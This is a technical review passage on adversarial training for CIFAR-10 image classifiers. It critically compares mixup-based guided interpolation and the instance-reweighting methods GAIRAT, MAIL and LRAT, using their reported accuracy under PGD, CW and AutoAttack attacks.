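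Mixup alone does little against an attack with several steps. In *Interpolated Adversarial Training* (Lamb, Verma and colleagues, 2019), adding mixup to the ordinary training of a Wide ResNet reduced the error on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images from 4.43% to 3.25%, and the error under a one-step attack from 56.92% to 32.63%. But PGD-20, a 20-step attack, still fooled the network on 99.27% of the images. The methods below therefore combine mixup with adversarial training. They differ in which images they blend and whether they attack before or after blending.

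### Guided interpolation step by step

Guided interpolation changes mixup in two ways. It blends only attackable images, and it always uses a weight of 0.5. For each batch of 128 images, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws 64 original training images, attacks them with PGD-10, and puts the ones that fool the network on a list.
2. It draws 64 blended images, made from the list of the previous epoch, and attacks them as well.
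3. It updates the network on all 128 attacked images.

When the next epoch begins, the algorithm pairs images from the new list at random and averages each pair. The list is up to an epoch out of date when the algorithm uses the blends, but this probably matters little because Zheng and colleagues' transfer results suggest that most attackable images stay attackable from one epoch to the next.

Suppose a truck and a ship are both on the list, and one pixel value is 100 in the truck image and 180 in the ship image. The blend has 140 there, and its label is half "truck" and half "ship". The attack may then move the value anywhere from 132 to 148. It tries to raise the loss on the blended label,

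$$-\tfrac12 \ln p_{\text{truck}} - \tfrac12 \ln p_{\text{ship}},$$

which is never lower than 0.69, the value when the network gives each class a probability of 0.5.

After the attack, the network might give "truck" 0.25, "ship" 0.15 and "car" 0.40, for a loss of 1.64. The update raises the "truck" score with strength 0.25 and the "ship" score with strength 0.35 (the label minus the prediction), and lowers the "car" score with strength 0.40. If the network had given "truck" more than 0.5, the update would have lowered that score too. A blend of two classes therefore penalises high confidence in either of them, whereas the usual label for a single photograph never penalises high confidence in the photograph's own class.

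The journal version, *Decision Boundary-aware Data Augmentation for Adversarial Training*, renames the method CODA. Its abstract describes the same use of information from the previous epoch and presents the new data as close to the decision boundary.

### Why the weight is fixed

Chen and colleagues fix the weight because they think training with random weights harms robustness. With random weights, a blend 10% of the way from the truck to the ship is labelled 10% "ship", and a blend 20% of the way is labelled 20% "ship", so the network learns to shift its confidence gradually all the way from one image to the other. Adversarial training instead requires predictions that stay constant around each image and change sharply somewhere between the classes.

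A fixed weight of 0.5 leaves most of that line unconstrained. The training targets are even probabilities at the midpoint and full confidence at the ends, where the original images are. A network can meet these targets with either a gradual or a sharp change, so the fixed weight allows sharp transitions but doesn't produce them, and the sharpness has to come from the attacks on the original images.

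A small experiment showed the difference. It used 1,600 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and trucks, each compressed to two numbers, to train a small four-layer network. The network's confidence changed abruptly between the classes after standard adversarial training, gradually after adversarial training with mixup, and fairly abruptly after guided interpolation. Plots of full ResNet-18 networks' predictions on 2,000 test images showed a similar contrast.

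These plots support the claim about what mixup teaches, but they don't show that mixup is harmful. A gradual change in confidence can still put the decision boundary halfway between two photographs. In the example above, the halfway point is 40 brightness levels from each original at that pixel, which is five times the attack's limit. Any harm would have to come from lower confidence near the original images, which could make them easier to flip with a perturbation in another direction.

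### The 90% attackable rate

Chen and colleagues report that nearly 90% of their blended images were attackable and that this rate held steady throughout training, while the rate for the original images fell. The rate for ordinary mixup blends was much lower and also fell. If 40% of the original images and 90% of the blends are attackable, making blends half of each batch raises the attackable share from 40% to 65%.

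Blended images need their own counting rule because they have two source labels. Chen and colleagues count a blend as attackable if the prediction after the attack matches neither:

$$h_\theta(\tilde{x}) \neq y_i \quad\text{and}\quad h_\theta(\tilde{x}) \neq y_j.$$

The truck and ship blend above is attackable because the network classified it as a car. It would have been guarded if the network had classified it as a ship.

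Under this rule, if a network guesses at random among ten classes, 80% of the blends are attackable when the two labels differ and 90% when they are the same. If a tenth of the pairs share a label, the overall rate is 81%. A reported rate of 90% is therefore slightly above random guessing, and means the attacked network predicted one of the source classes about half as often as a random guess would.

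The 90% figure also doesn't separate the effect of the attack from the difficulty of the blend. The average of a truck and a ship is a strange picture, and the network might classify it as a car before any attack. Counts for ordinary images include such errors too, but the error rate without an attack is usually modest and easy to report. The same rate should be reported for blends. If it were 70%, the attack would account for only about 20 of the 90 points.

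The attack's objective also differs from what the rule counts. The attack raises the loss, which it can do by driving just one of the two probabilities towards zero. If it leaves "truck" at 0.6 and pushes "ship" down to 0.001, the loss is 3.7, but the blend is guarded because the prediction is "truck". If it instead lowers both to 0.1 and another class has the highest probability, the blend is attackable even though the loss is only 2.3.

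The rule also fits poorly with CODA's aim of producing data close to the decision boundary. A halfway blend of a truck and a ship may well lie near the boundary between those two classes, but crossing that boundary doesn't make it attackable, because the network has to predict a class that matches neither source. In a problem with only two classes, a blend of both could never be attackable, so the airplane and truck experiment provides no evidence about the supply of attackable examples.

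The steady rate shows that the network never learned to resist attacks on most of these blends. One reason may be that it hardly ever trains on the same blend twice. A list of 20,000 attackable images contains about 200 million possible pairs, so memorising them isn't feasible. But random mixup blends are just as new and their rate fell, so novelty can't be the whole reason. The difficult source images and the even weight probably both contribute. Guided interpolation differs from ordinary mixup in both respects, so comparing the two methods doesn't show how much each contributes.

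### Robustness under PGD-20 and AutoAttack

Chen and colleagues trained these networks on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, for 75 epochs with TRADES and 60 epochs otherwise. In the runs with guided interpolation, they left out the blends at first, reasoning that enough original images are attackable early in training. The table shows accuracy on test images.

| Network and method | PGD-20, best checkpoint | PGD-20, end | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, end |
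|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 51.05% | 45.47% | 47.25% | 43.28% |
| ResNet-18, guided interpolation | 53.57% | 52.06% | 47.91% | 45.59% |
| Wide ResNet, standard | 53.66% | 47.94% | 50.96% | 45.82% |
| Wide ResNet, guided interpolation | 55.92% | 51.42% | 51.92% | 46.70% |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES | 55.33% | 53.16% | 52.54% | 50.09% |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES with guided interpolation | 57.45% | 56.91% | 53.37% | 53.08% |

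Guided interpolation improves every figure in this table, but most of its advantage on ResNet-18 disappears under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. At the best checkpoint, the gain is 2.52 points under PGD-20 and 0.66 points under AutoAttack. At the end of training, it is 6.59 points under PGD-20 and 2.31 under AutoAttack. The 0.66-point gain is 66 images out of 10,000, and Chen and colleagues report one figure per method, with no measure of variation between runs.

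At the end of training, the standard ResNet-18's accuracy is 2.2 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, while the accuracy of the network trained on blends is 6.5 points lower. PGD-20 therefore overestimates the robustness of the network trained on blends by more. Some of that network's apparent robustness is probably due to gradient masking, but confirming this would require separate results for each of AutoAttack's component attacks.

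The results on robust overfitting also depend on the network. On ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy fell 4.0 points between the best checkpoint and the last without blends, and 2.3 points with them. On the Wide ResNet, the drop was about the same (5.1 points without blends and 5.2 with them). With TRADES on a slightly deeper Wide ResNet, blends reduced the drop from 2.5 points to 0.3. A ResNet-18 with standard training and early stopping reaches 47.25% under AutoAttack, which is better than guided interpolation at the end of training.

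With TRADES on a ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy fell only from 48.53% at the best checkpoint to 48.41% at the end of training, so guided interpolation had little decline to prevent. It raised those figures to 48.96% and 48.45%.

On SVHN, they used a limit of 4/255. Accuracy rose from 74.52% to 77.98% under PGD-20, but only from 74.86% to 75.10% under CW, which attacks the margin between class scores. They didn't report AutoAttack results for SVHN, but the small gain under CW suggests that the gain under AutoAttack would have been small too.

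Guided interpolation doesn't prevent catastrophic overfitting. With FastAT, accuracy under AutoAttack still fell to 0.00% by the end of training on both ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet. At the best checkpoint, guided interpolation raised AutoAttack accuracy from 41.03% to 42.88% on ResNet-18 but lowered it from 43.70% to 41.91% on the Wide ResNet. Chen and colleagues also combined the method with geometry-aware reweighting, where the gap between PGD-20 accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy is far larger.

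In another experiment, replacing PGD-10 with a ten-step CW attack during training raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 53.57% to 59.65% but lowered accuracy under CW from 50.07% to 47.79%. The paper calls this result promising, but the network's accuracy is about 12 points lower under CW, which uses a different loss, than under PGD-20. The higher PGD-20 score therefore probably doesn't mean the network is more robust.

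### Testing the explanation

If a shortage of attackable examples is the main obstacle, adding more should help almost regardless of how the images are blended. Chen and colleagues tried other fixed blending weights on ResNet-18, still using only attackable images. The first row is standard adversarial training.

| Weight of one image | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|
| No blending | 51.05% | 49.86% |
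| 0.1 | 47.88% | 46.85% |
| 0.2 | 49.72% | 48.30% |
| 0.3 | 52.27% | 48.88% |
| 0.4 | 52.81% | 49.08% |
| 0.5 | 53.57% | 50.07% |

Blending weights of 0.1 and 0.2 did worse against attacks than no blending. Under the CW attack, weights of 0.3 and 0.4 also did worse, and 0.5 was only 0.21 points better. Raising the weight improved accuracy under attack but lowered accuracy on unaltered images, from 84.42% at 0.1 to 81.59% at 0.5.

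A blend with a weight of 0.1 is close to a copy of a difficult photograph. If the pixel values are 100 and 180, the blend has 172, only eight levels from the original ship. Filling half of each batch with these near-copies is much like training more often on attackable images, and it cost about three points. This fits the evidence that fitting hard images closely does harm, and it is a problem for the idea that any additional attackable examples are beneficial. (The rate of 90% applies to blends with a weight of 0.5, so the share at 0.1 might have been lower.)

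Chen and colleagues' account of linear behaviour is another possible explanation. At a weight of 0.1, the label trains the network to lower its confidence by 10% only a short way from a photograph, which could weaken the constant region around that photograph. Under either explanation, the type of blend and its label matter more than how many attackable images it contains.

They also compared the fixed weight of 0.5 with random weights, drawn from either a uniform distribution or a beta distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. The fixed weight gave higher accuracy under PGD-20. They attribute this to linear behaviour, but a simpler possibility is that one of the random weights was often too small. Under a uniform distribution, the smaller of the two weights falls below 0.2 in 40% of the blends, and the table shows that fixed weights that small also did harm.

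Varying the proportion of blends in each batch also tests whether a larger attackable share helps. Assuming 40% of originals and 90% of blends are attackable, the share would be about 65% with the usual 64 of each, 73% with 43 originals and 85 blends, and 57% with 85 originals and 43 blends. The even split gave the highest accuracy, at 53.57% under PGD-20 and 50.07% under CW. Training with more blends gave 53.05% and 49.33%, and training with fewer gave 51.98% and 49.47%. Raising the share beyond the even split didn't help, though the batches with more blends also contained fewer real photographs, which may have cancelled out a benefit.

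Starting the blends in the first epoch instead of after epoch 30 made almost no difference under PGD-20 (53.60% compared with 53.57%) and was worse under CW (49.13% compared with 50.07%). This fits the theory of Chen and colleagues, who expected little benefit early on, when many original images are still attackable, but it would also fit any other theory in which the problem begins when the learning rate falls.

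None of these experiments tests whether the source images need to be attackable. Testing this would require a comparison that blends random or guarded pairs with the same fixed weight of 0.5 and the same batches. If those blends worked equally well, the benefit would have to come from something other than choosing attackable images, such as the softer labels or the variety of the blends. *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation*, like Chen and colleagues, credits the method with generating more attackable data, but this is premature without that comparison.

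### How much training each method gets

The number of batches in an epoch could also account for part of the gain. Chen and colleagues say that every method trains on the same amount of data, and their standard method uses 128 original images per batch where guided interpolation uses 64 originals and 64 blends. However, their algorithm leaves the number of batches as a setting and they don't give its value. There are two natural choices for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10:

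| Batches per epoch | Updates compared with the standard method | Average uses of each original per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 391 | the same | about half |
| 782 | twice as many | about one |

Their statement about equal data suggests 391 batches. In that case the updates match, but the network sees each original half as often once the blends begin, about 15 times instead of 30 between epochs 30 and 60. Robust overfitting sets in during this period, and a network that sees each photograph less often has less opportunity to memorise it. The blends could therefore reduce the decline simply by replacing originals.

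With 782 batches, the network would see the originals as often as under standard training, but it would get twice as many updates and training would require twice as many attacks, so neither choice holds everything constant. A fair test would give both networks the same number of updates and replace half of each baseline batch with some other kind of new image, so that both networks see the originals equally often.

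### Blending without looking for attackable images

Other researchers have combined mixup with adversarial training without selecting attackable images. Rice and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 2.0, and 1.4 worked best. The learning curves were noisy, but robust test error kept falling through training, so mixup reduced robust overfitting. But its best result was only about as good as standard adversarial training with early stopping.

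Lamb and colleagues instead aimed to recover some of the ordinary accuracy that a model loses in adversarial training. Their method attacks the original images and then blends them, without attacking the blends themselves. It averages the loss on the blended attacked images with the loss on blended unaltered images. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the error on unaltered test images fell from 12.32% to 6.45%, while the error under PGD-20 hardly changed (54.87% and 54.89%). *Mixup Inference* (2019) likewise describes the method as improving ordinary accuracy with similar robustness.

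Later tests cast doubt on this robustness. When Chen and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet this way, it reached 50.85% accuracy under PGD-20 but only 11.51% under AutoAttack, and its AutoAttack accuracy had fallen to 3.87% by the end of training. The gap was smaller on ResNet-18, with 41.11% under PGD-20 and 36.43% under AutoAttack. Lamb and colleagues had found no sign of gradient masking in their own networks when they attacked with up to 1,000 steps, used larger limits, and transferred attacks from other networks, but AutoAttack didn't exist yet. The two groups trained separate networks, so the later results don't prove that the original networks were equally weak, but they do mean that the PGD figures are not enough to establish the original networks' robustness.

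Lamb and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why blending should preserve robustness. For two classes and a network that behaves linearly around each image, they show that the loss on blended attacked images is approximately an upper bound on the loss when each attacked image is perturbed slightly further. Reducing the loss on the blends therefore limits the damage from that extra perturbation. The result assumes that the network already classifies every attacked training image correctly, so that the attackable share is zero. Adversarially trained networks rarely achieve this on CIFAR-10, so the theorem does not cover the training images that guided interpolation relies on.

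The order of attacking and blending seems to matter. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) compared the two orders on CIFAR-10 and concluded that blending before attacking gives more robustness, with some loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Guided interpolation also blends first, which may explain part of its advantage over Lamb and colleagues' method.

*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) reported the largest gains from blending, though it did not consider attackability. The researchers combined several kinds of blending with a running average of the network's weights. They trained a Wide ResNet with TRADES for 400 epochs and tested it with AutoAttack plus another strong attack. Mixup improved robust accuracy by 0.91 points over random cropping, which also used averaged weights. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one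 photograph into another, improved it by 3.06 points.

Without weight averaging, mixup and CutMix both prevented the decline in robustness, but only mixup lowered the best accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that averaging the weights works like a vote among networks from different moments in training, and it helps most when those networks are equally accurate but make different mistakes. In their account, blending examples keeps the later networks from getting worse, so all of them are worth including in the average.

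CutMix preserves the fine detail of real photographs inside each region, whereas mixup overlays two images everywhere. That may be why CutMix loses less accuracy, though this is a guess. Rebuffi and colleagues didn't count attackable examples, so their blends may also have raised the share of them. But their explanation doesn't depend on such a rise, and their gain from CutMix is several times the 0.66 to 0.96 points that guided interpolation added to standard adversarial training under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint. The training setups differ too much for an exact comparison.

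### Blending versions of one image

Later methods blend different versions of the same photograph, so both sources have the same label. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (Ye, Kannan and Prasanna, 2024) blends an image with its own attacked version. It uses only 4,000 labels for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for SVHN. A teacher network, trained on both labelled and unlabelled images without attacks, estimates the missing labels.

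Their blend is

$$x(\alpha) = x + \alpha\,(x_{\text{PGD}} - x),$$

where $x_{\text{PGD}}$ is the attacked image and $\alpha$ (unrelated to the mixup parameter) sets how much of the perturbation to keep. They measure how far the blend has crossed the decision boundary by

$$d(\alpha) = \max_k s_k - s_y,$$

where $s_k$ is the network's probability for class $k$, after a rescaling that makes the probabilities more or less even. This margin is zero while the network is right and grows as it becomes more confidently wrong. The method looks for the largest $\alpha$ that keeps the margin within a set threshold.

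It finds this value by repeatedly halving the range. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the network still classifies the image correctly, so the search moves up to 0.75. There the margin is 0.3, which is too large, so it moves down to 0.625, where the margin is 0.1. After three steps the answer lies between 0.625 and 0.75. The algorithm takes the upper end, 0.75, so a pixel that PGD moved by eight levels now moves by six. The search takes little compute because each step needs only one prediction and no new attack. If even the full attack stays within the threshold, the image keeps its full perturbation.

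For unlabelled images, the method replaces $s_y$ with an average of the probabilities, weighted by the teacher's estimates. When the teacher is unsure, the margin reaches the threshold sooner, so those images usually get weaker attacks.

Guided interpolation creates extra attackable images, whereas margin-based interpolation weakens attacks that already succeed by a wide margin and uses both the weakened and full-strength versions in its loss. Ye and colleagues also change the perturbation limit during training. Their best schedule raises it to 10/255 by epoch 70 and then returns it to 8/255.

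With the full method, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.68% to 51.21% on CIFAR-10, from 49.12% to 49.83% on SVHN and from 26.18% to 26.39% on CIFAR-100, each averaged over three runs. Separating the two changes on CIFAR-10 shows how little the blending contributes:

| Perturbation limit during training | AutoAttack, no blending | AutoAttack, with blending |
|---|---|---|
| Always 8/255 | 50.68% | 50.90% |
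| Rises gradually to 8/255 | 50.66% | 50.52% |
| Rises to 10/255, then 8/255 | 50.85% | 51.21% |

Ye and colleagues' claim that blending consistently improves robustness holds under PGD-20, but under AutoAttack blending made one of the three schedules slightly worse. Only the last row shows a gain clearly larger than the variation between runs, with standard deviations ranging from 0.05 to 0.22 points.

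*Robust Alignment* (2026) also blends versions of one image, but for a different reason. It takes two randomly altered copies of a photograph, such as two different crops, attacks both and blends the results. The network should then predict the probabilities it gives the two unattacked copies, blended in the same proportions. The aim is for the network's internal representation to change in proportion to the perturbation as long as the predicted class stays the same. Chen and colleagues regard linear behaviour between classes as a defect, so the two methods make nearly opposite assumptions about how a robust network should respond as the proportions of a blend change.

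The same paper casts doubt on the value of making more images near the decision boundary. Its "boundary samples" are correctly classified images that a perturbation of 0.8/255 can already flip, so they are among the easiest to attack. Reducing the attack on them to that size during training, or leaving it out, had almost no effect on the robustness of a ResNet-18, while reducing it on images farther from the boundary severely damaged robustness. However, there may be too few boundary samples to affect the result much, and the test left out images that the network already misclassified, which are also attackable.

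## Giving attackable examples more weight

Training can give existing attackable images more weight instead of making new ones. The best-known method is geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), from the paper that introduced the terms "attackable" and "guarded". It multiplies each image's loss by a weight that gets smaller the more PGD steps the image withstands (a number called κ). GAIRAT does much better than standard adversarial training against PGD but much worse against AutoAttack.

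### The case for unequal weights

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* argues that a network can't fit all the attacked training images, so training should use its limited capacity on the images that most affect where the decision boundary lies. It argues that these are the attackable images, because they lie closest to the boundary. It compares them to the support vectors in a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier whose boundary depends only on the training points nearest to it.

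The paper argues that training on the growing number of guarded images mostly reinforces what the network has already learned. It attributes robust overfitting to the little attention left for the attackable images.

Cross-entropy loss already gives more weight to images that the network gets wrong, but according to the GAIRAT paper, a "blocking effect" makes loss a poorer guide to importance in adversarial training than in ordinary training. The attack searches for high-loss versions of each image, and training teaches the network to prevent them, so important images no longer have unusually high losses. GAIRAT therefore bases its extra weights on how quickly an attack succeeds on each image.

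The paper argues for the blocking effect but doesn't measure it. The loss clearly still provides some guidance, since the images that the network gets most wrong still influence training the most.

### How GAIRAT sets the weights

With an attack of $K$ steps, the usual weight is

$$w = \frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}.$$

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the weight always lies between 0 and 1. The setting $\lambda$ moves the point at which it drops. These are the weights for ten steps and $\lambda = -1$:

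| κ | Value inside tanh | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.12 |
| 10 | −6 | 0.00 (about 0.000006) |

The algorithm then divides each weight by the total for the batch. Suppose a batch of ten images has four with a κ of 2, one with a κ of 5 and five with a κ of 10. Each image with a κ of 2 receives about 24% of the total weight, compared with 10% under standard training. The five images with a κ of 10 together receive less than 0.001%.

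Because the weights depend on κ, a guarded image can get more weight than an attackable one. For example, an attackable image that PGD flips only on its tenth step gets almost no weight, while a guarded image with a κ of 8 gets about 55 times as much.

All images have equal weight during an initial burn-in period, because distance to the decision boundary means little until the network has learned a sensible one. In the main experiments, this period lasts until about the first cut in the learning rate. Either shortening the burn-in or lowering $\lambda$, which concentrates the weight on fewer images, further raised robustness to PGD-20 and slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

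### The gain under PGD

The paper reports results for a Wide ResNet (WRN-32-10) trained on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, with a burn-in of 60 epochs and $\lambda = 0$. At the best checkpoint, GAIRAT correctly classified 57.81% of the test images after a PGD-20 attack, compared with 51.96% for standard adversarial training. These are medians of five runs, and the difference is more than ten times the larger standard deviation. Accuracy on unaltered images was only about one point lower with GAIRAT, at 85.75% compared with 86.92%.

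The advantage held under PGD+, which uses extra steps and restarts (55.61% compared with 51.28%). Raising the number of steps from 10 to 100 hardly changed the results. In the ResNet-18 runs, GAIRAT lowered robust error on test images but raised it on training images, so a larger share of the training images stayed attackable. These results looked like good evidence for giving attackable examples more weight.

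In the paper, applying the same weights to TRADES produced a gain of 6.9 points under PGD-20 but only 2.4 under PGD+, a more thorough attack.

### The loss under AutoAttack

Chen and colleagues tested GAIRAT with stronger attacks and combined it with guided interpolation, their method of blending attackable images. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images at the best checkpoint.

| Network and method | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack |
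|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 51.05% | 49.86% | 47.25% |
| ResNet-18, GAIRAT | 55.93% | 42.74% | 40.03% |
| ResNet-18, GAIRAT with guided interpolation | 60.57% | 43.07% | 40.36% |
| WRN-32-10, standard | 53.66% | 53.66% | 50.96% |
| WRN-32-10, GAIRAT | 56.69% | 44.63% | 42.26% |
| WRN-32-10, GAIRAT with guided interpolation | 64.97% | 46.71% | 44.84% |

On the Wide ResNet, GAIRAT is 3.0 points ahead of standard training under PGD-20 but 8.7 points behind under AutoAttack. Most of its losses already appear under CW. Jingfeng Zhang was a lead author of both the GAIRAT paper and the paper that reported these results.

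Adding guided interpolation to GAIRAT improved every figure, but the largest gains were under PGD-20, which overestimates GAIRAT's robustness. On the Wide ResNet, the gains were 8.28 points under PGD-20, 2.08 under CW and 2.58 under AutoAttack. On ResNet-18, they were 4.64 points under PGD-20 and 0.33 under both CW and AutoAttack. GAIRAT with guided interpolation is still about six or seven points less robust than plain adversarial training, and the gap between its PGD-20 and AutoAttack results has grown to 20 points.

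The weights and the blends probably reinforce each other. If blends make up half of each batch, about 90% of blends and 40% of original images are attackable, and guarded images get almost no weight, then blends account for roughly 69% of the batch's weight. Training then depends mainly on averaged photographs, and few real ones get full weight.

### Why PGD missed the errors

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) improved the attack by multiplying the network's class scores by ten before computing the loss. This doesn't change any prediction, because the highest score stays the highest, but it changes the gradient that PGD follows. GAIRAT's accuracy under PGD-20 fell from about 54% to 43.89%. For networks trained with standard or friendly adversarial training, ordinary PGD was the most effective version,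 and scaling the scores up made the attack weaker.

They attribute the misleading results to a subtle form of gradient masking and say that scaling strengthens the gradient. But PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a change in its direction probably matters more. To see how the direction can change, suppose the network gives "truck", the correct class, a score of 1.0, "car" 0.8, and each of the other eight classes 0.5. The easiest way to flip the prediction is to raise the "car" score above the "truck" score.

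Cross-entropy divides the attack's upward push among the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities. With these scores, only 14% of the push goes to "car", and the rest goes to eight classes that are further behind. Multiplying the scores by ten gives 10, 8 and 5, and "car" then receives 72%, so the attack concentrates on the closest wrong class, much as CW does. Taking more steps with the original scores wouldn't help, because each step would still go in a poor direction.

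Networks trained with standard adversarial training usually have wider gaps between their class scores, so PGD already focuses on the wrong class with the highest score. Multiplying those scores by ten can push the correct class's probability so close to 1 that the gradient nearly vanishes, which would explain why scaling weakens the attack on these networks.

This explanation requires GAIRAT to leave unusually small gaps between scores. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) found that it does in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*. They measured the score margin, the quantity that CW attacks, on attacked CIFAR-10 training images. After standard adversarial training, the margins formed two peaks, one of easy images with large margins and one of difficult images near zero. After GAIRAT and several related methods, they formed a single sharp peak near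 zero. The weights had lowered the margins of the easy images without raising those of the difficult ones.

The weight formula suggests how this could happen. Once an image withstands six or seven steps, its weight is close to zero and training no longer increases its margin. If updates for other images then move the boundary towards it, its weight rises only after it has become easy to flip again. Training therefore does little to make the network withstand more than PGD-10 on each image, and a better attack can flip images that only just withstand PGD-10.

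An image with a small margin isn't necessarily vulnerable. Kanai and colleagues show that an image is safe from every permitted attack if its margin is larger than $(L_{\hat{k}} + L_y)\,\varepsilon$, where $L_y$ is the steepest rate at which the correct class's score can change with the input and $L_{\hat{k}}$ is the steepest rate among all the classes. Halving every score would halve both the margin and this threshold, leaving the image exactly as safe. But their direct tests are consistent with the margins, since nearly all the methods that favour vulnerable images beat standard training under PGD but lost to it under the strongest attacks.

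### The reply about unseen attacks

The final version of *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* responds to Chen and colleagues' results by saying that training under PGD defends very well against PGD but not equally well against every other attack. It adds that nobody should expect a defence trained on one attack to stop them all, and suggests that future work include more attacks in training.

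The reply is true but doesn't explain the difference between the two methods. Standard adversarial training also uses only PGD, and on the Wide ResNet it did just as well under CW as under PGD-20, whereas GAIRAT lost 12 points. The weights must therefore account for most of GAIRAT's drop. When Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, trained on CW instead with GAIRAT's weight formula, the network still performed poorly under CW.

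The GAIRAT paper also reports one AutoAttack result of its own, for a network trained with 500,000 additional images. The network scored 59.64%, compared with 59.53% for the same kind of training without the weights. This version of GAIRAT trains on both a PGD and a CW attack for each image, with weights of $w$ and $1-w$, so a guarded image gets nearly full weight on its CW version instead of dropping out. It avoided the loss of robustness, but it did so by no longer giving some images more total weight than others.

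### Margins instead of step counts

If κ is a bad measure of vulnerability, a better measure might rescue the idea. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, proposed a method called MAIL that replaces κ with a margin between probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PM} = p_y - \max_{j \neq y} p_j.$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class, and the other term is the highest probability of any wrong class. If the network gives an attacked image of a truck 0.35 for "truck" and 0.45 for "car", the margin is 0.35 − 0.45 = −0.10. The margin lies between −1 and 1, and an image is attackable exactly when the margin computed on its attacked version is negative.

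The evidence against step counts includes one image on which PGD's loss stopped rising after about 14 steps and the attack still hadn't succeeded after 50. A modified PGD, which adjusts its step size and carries momentum from one step to the next, flipped the same image at step 15. GAIRAT would have treated this image as one of the safest.

A single image could be a rare exception, but a small proportion of the CIFAR-10 training images that had reached the maximum κ of 10 were also vulnerable. GAIRAT would give these vulnerable images almost no weight. Images with a κ of 7 and images with a κ of 9 also had nearly the same typical margin, and margins varied widely among images with the same κ.

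MAIL turns the margin into a weight with

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-\beta)}},$$

where $\beta$ is the margin at which the weight is one half and $\gamma$ sets how steeply it falls. As in GAIRAT, all images count equally until the first cut in the learning rate.

On ResNet-18, standard adversarial training scored 36.32% under AutoAttack with GAIRAT's weights and 44.10% with MAIL's. MAIL changed the shape of the weight formula as well as the measure, so the new measure may not explain the whole improvement. The same network scored 44.90% without any weights, so MAIL recovered most of the accuracy lost with GAIRAT's weights but did not improve on unweighted training.

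MAIL did better with TRADES, where AutoAttack accuracy on ResNet-18 rose from 48.10% to 50.60%. The two versions use different settings. With standard training, $\gamma$ is 10 and $\beta$ is −0.5, so an attackable image with a margin of −0.1 counts about 8,000 times as much as a guarded one with a margin of 0.8. With TRADES, $\gamma$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 0, so it counts 3.3 times as much. The TRADES version also applies the weights only to the part of the loss that compares predictions before and after the attack, so every image keeps its full weight in the part that trains on unaltered images.

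Mild weights could therefore explain the gain with TRADES. But when Wang and his co-authors used the same mild settings to add margin weights to MART, a method that already treats misclassified images differently, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.40% to 47.20%.

### Local reweighting

Gao and colleagues questioned whether an image has a single level of vulnerability. They ranked the training images by vulnerability to PGD and then to CW, and the 10,000 most vulnerable images differed between the two rankings. An image that looks safe under PGD could therefore get little weight even though CW can flip it. They also found that GAIRAT gave about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images a weight below 0.2.

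The rankings may disagree partly because they use different measures of vulnerability. The PGD ranking uses the probability of the correct class, while the CW ranking uses that probability minus the highest probability of any wrong class. These two scores can rank images differently even if both attacks produce identical inputs.

Their method, locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), attacks each image with both PGD and CW and trains on both results. Each attacked version gets the weight

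$$w = 2\,\sqrt{1-V},$$

where $V$ is the vulnerability score, with lower values for more vulnerable versions. If PGD leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.2, the weight is 1.79, and if it leaves 0.95, the weight is 0.45. The ratio is 4, whereas GAIRAT's weights can differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Despite its name, the method still gives some images more total weight than others, but no image comes close to dropping out.

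LRAT also sets a minimum total weight of 0.1 for each image and makes up any shortfall with a loss on the unaltered image. According to the formula, a shortfall occurs only if the network is more than 99.9% sure of the correct class after both attacks, which must be rare in adversarial training. Yet adding this minimum raised AutoAttack accuracy on ResNet-18 from 47.80% to 48.60%. Normalising the weights changes the threshold somewhat, but it is still hard to see how such a rare correction could produce the whole improvement.

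A simplified version that trains only on PGD, with the same mild weights, scored 47.72% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.57% for standard adversarial training. Even this mild weighting by vulnerability to PGD thus lowered accuracy by nearly a percentage point.

### Results of weighting under AutoAttack

The table compares each method with the same kind of training without weights, using CIFAR-10. Each pair of figures comes from a single paper, and training settings differ between papers, so only the differences within a row are meaningful.

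| Weighting | Added to | Network | AutoAttack without weights | AutoAttack with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | standard training | ResNet-18 | 47.25% | 40.03% |
| GAIRAT | standard training | WRN-32-10 | 50.96% | 42.26% |
| MAIL | standard training | ResNet-18 | 44.90% | 44.22% |
| MAIL | standard training | WRN-32-10 | 48.46% | 47.10% |
| MAIL | TRADES | ResNet-18 | 48.10% | 50.60% |
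| MAIL | TRADES | WRN-32-10 | 53.40% | 53.90% |
| LRAT | standard training | ResNet-18 | 48.57% | 48.60% |
| LRAT | standard training | WRN-32-10 | 46.21% | 46.13% |
| LRAT | TRADES | ResNet-18 | 48.15% | 48.24% |
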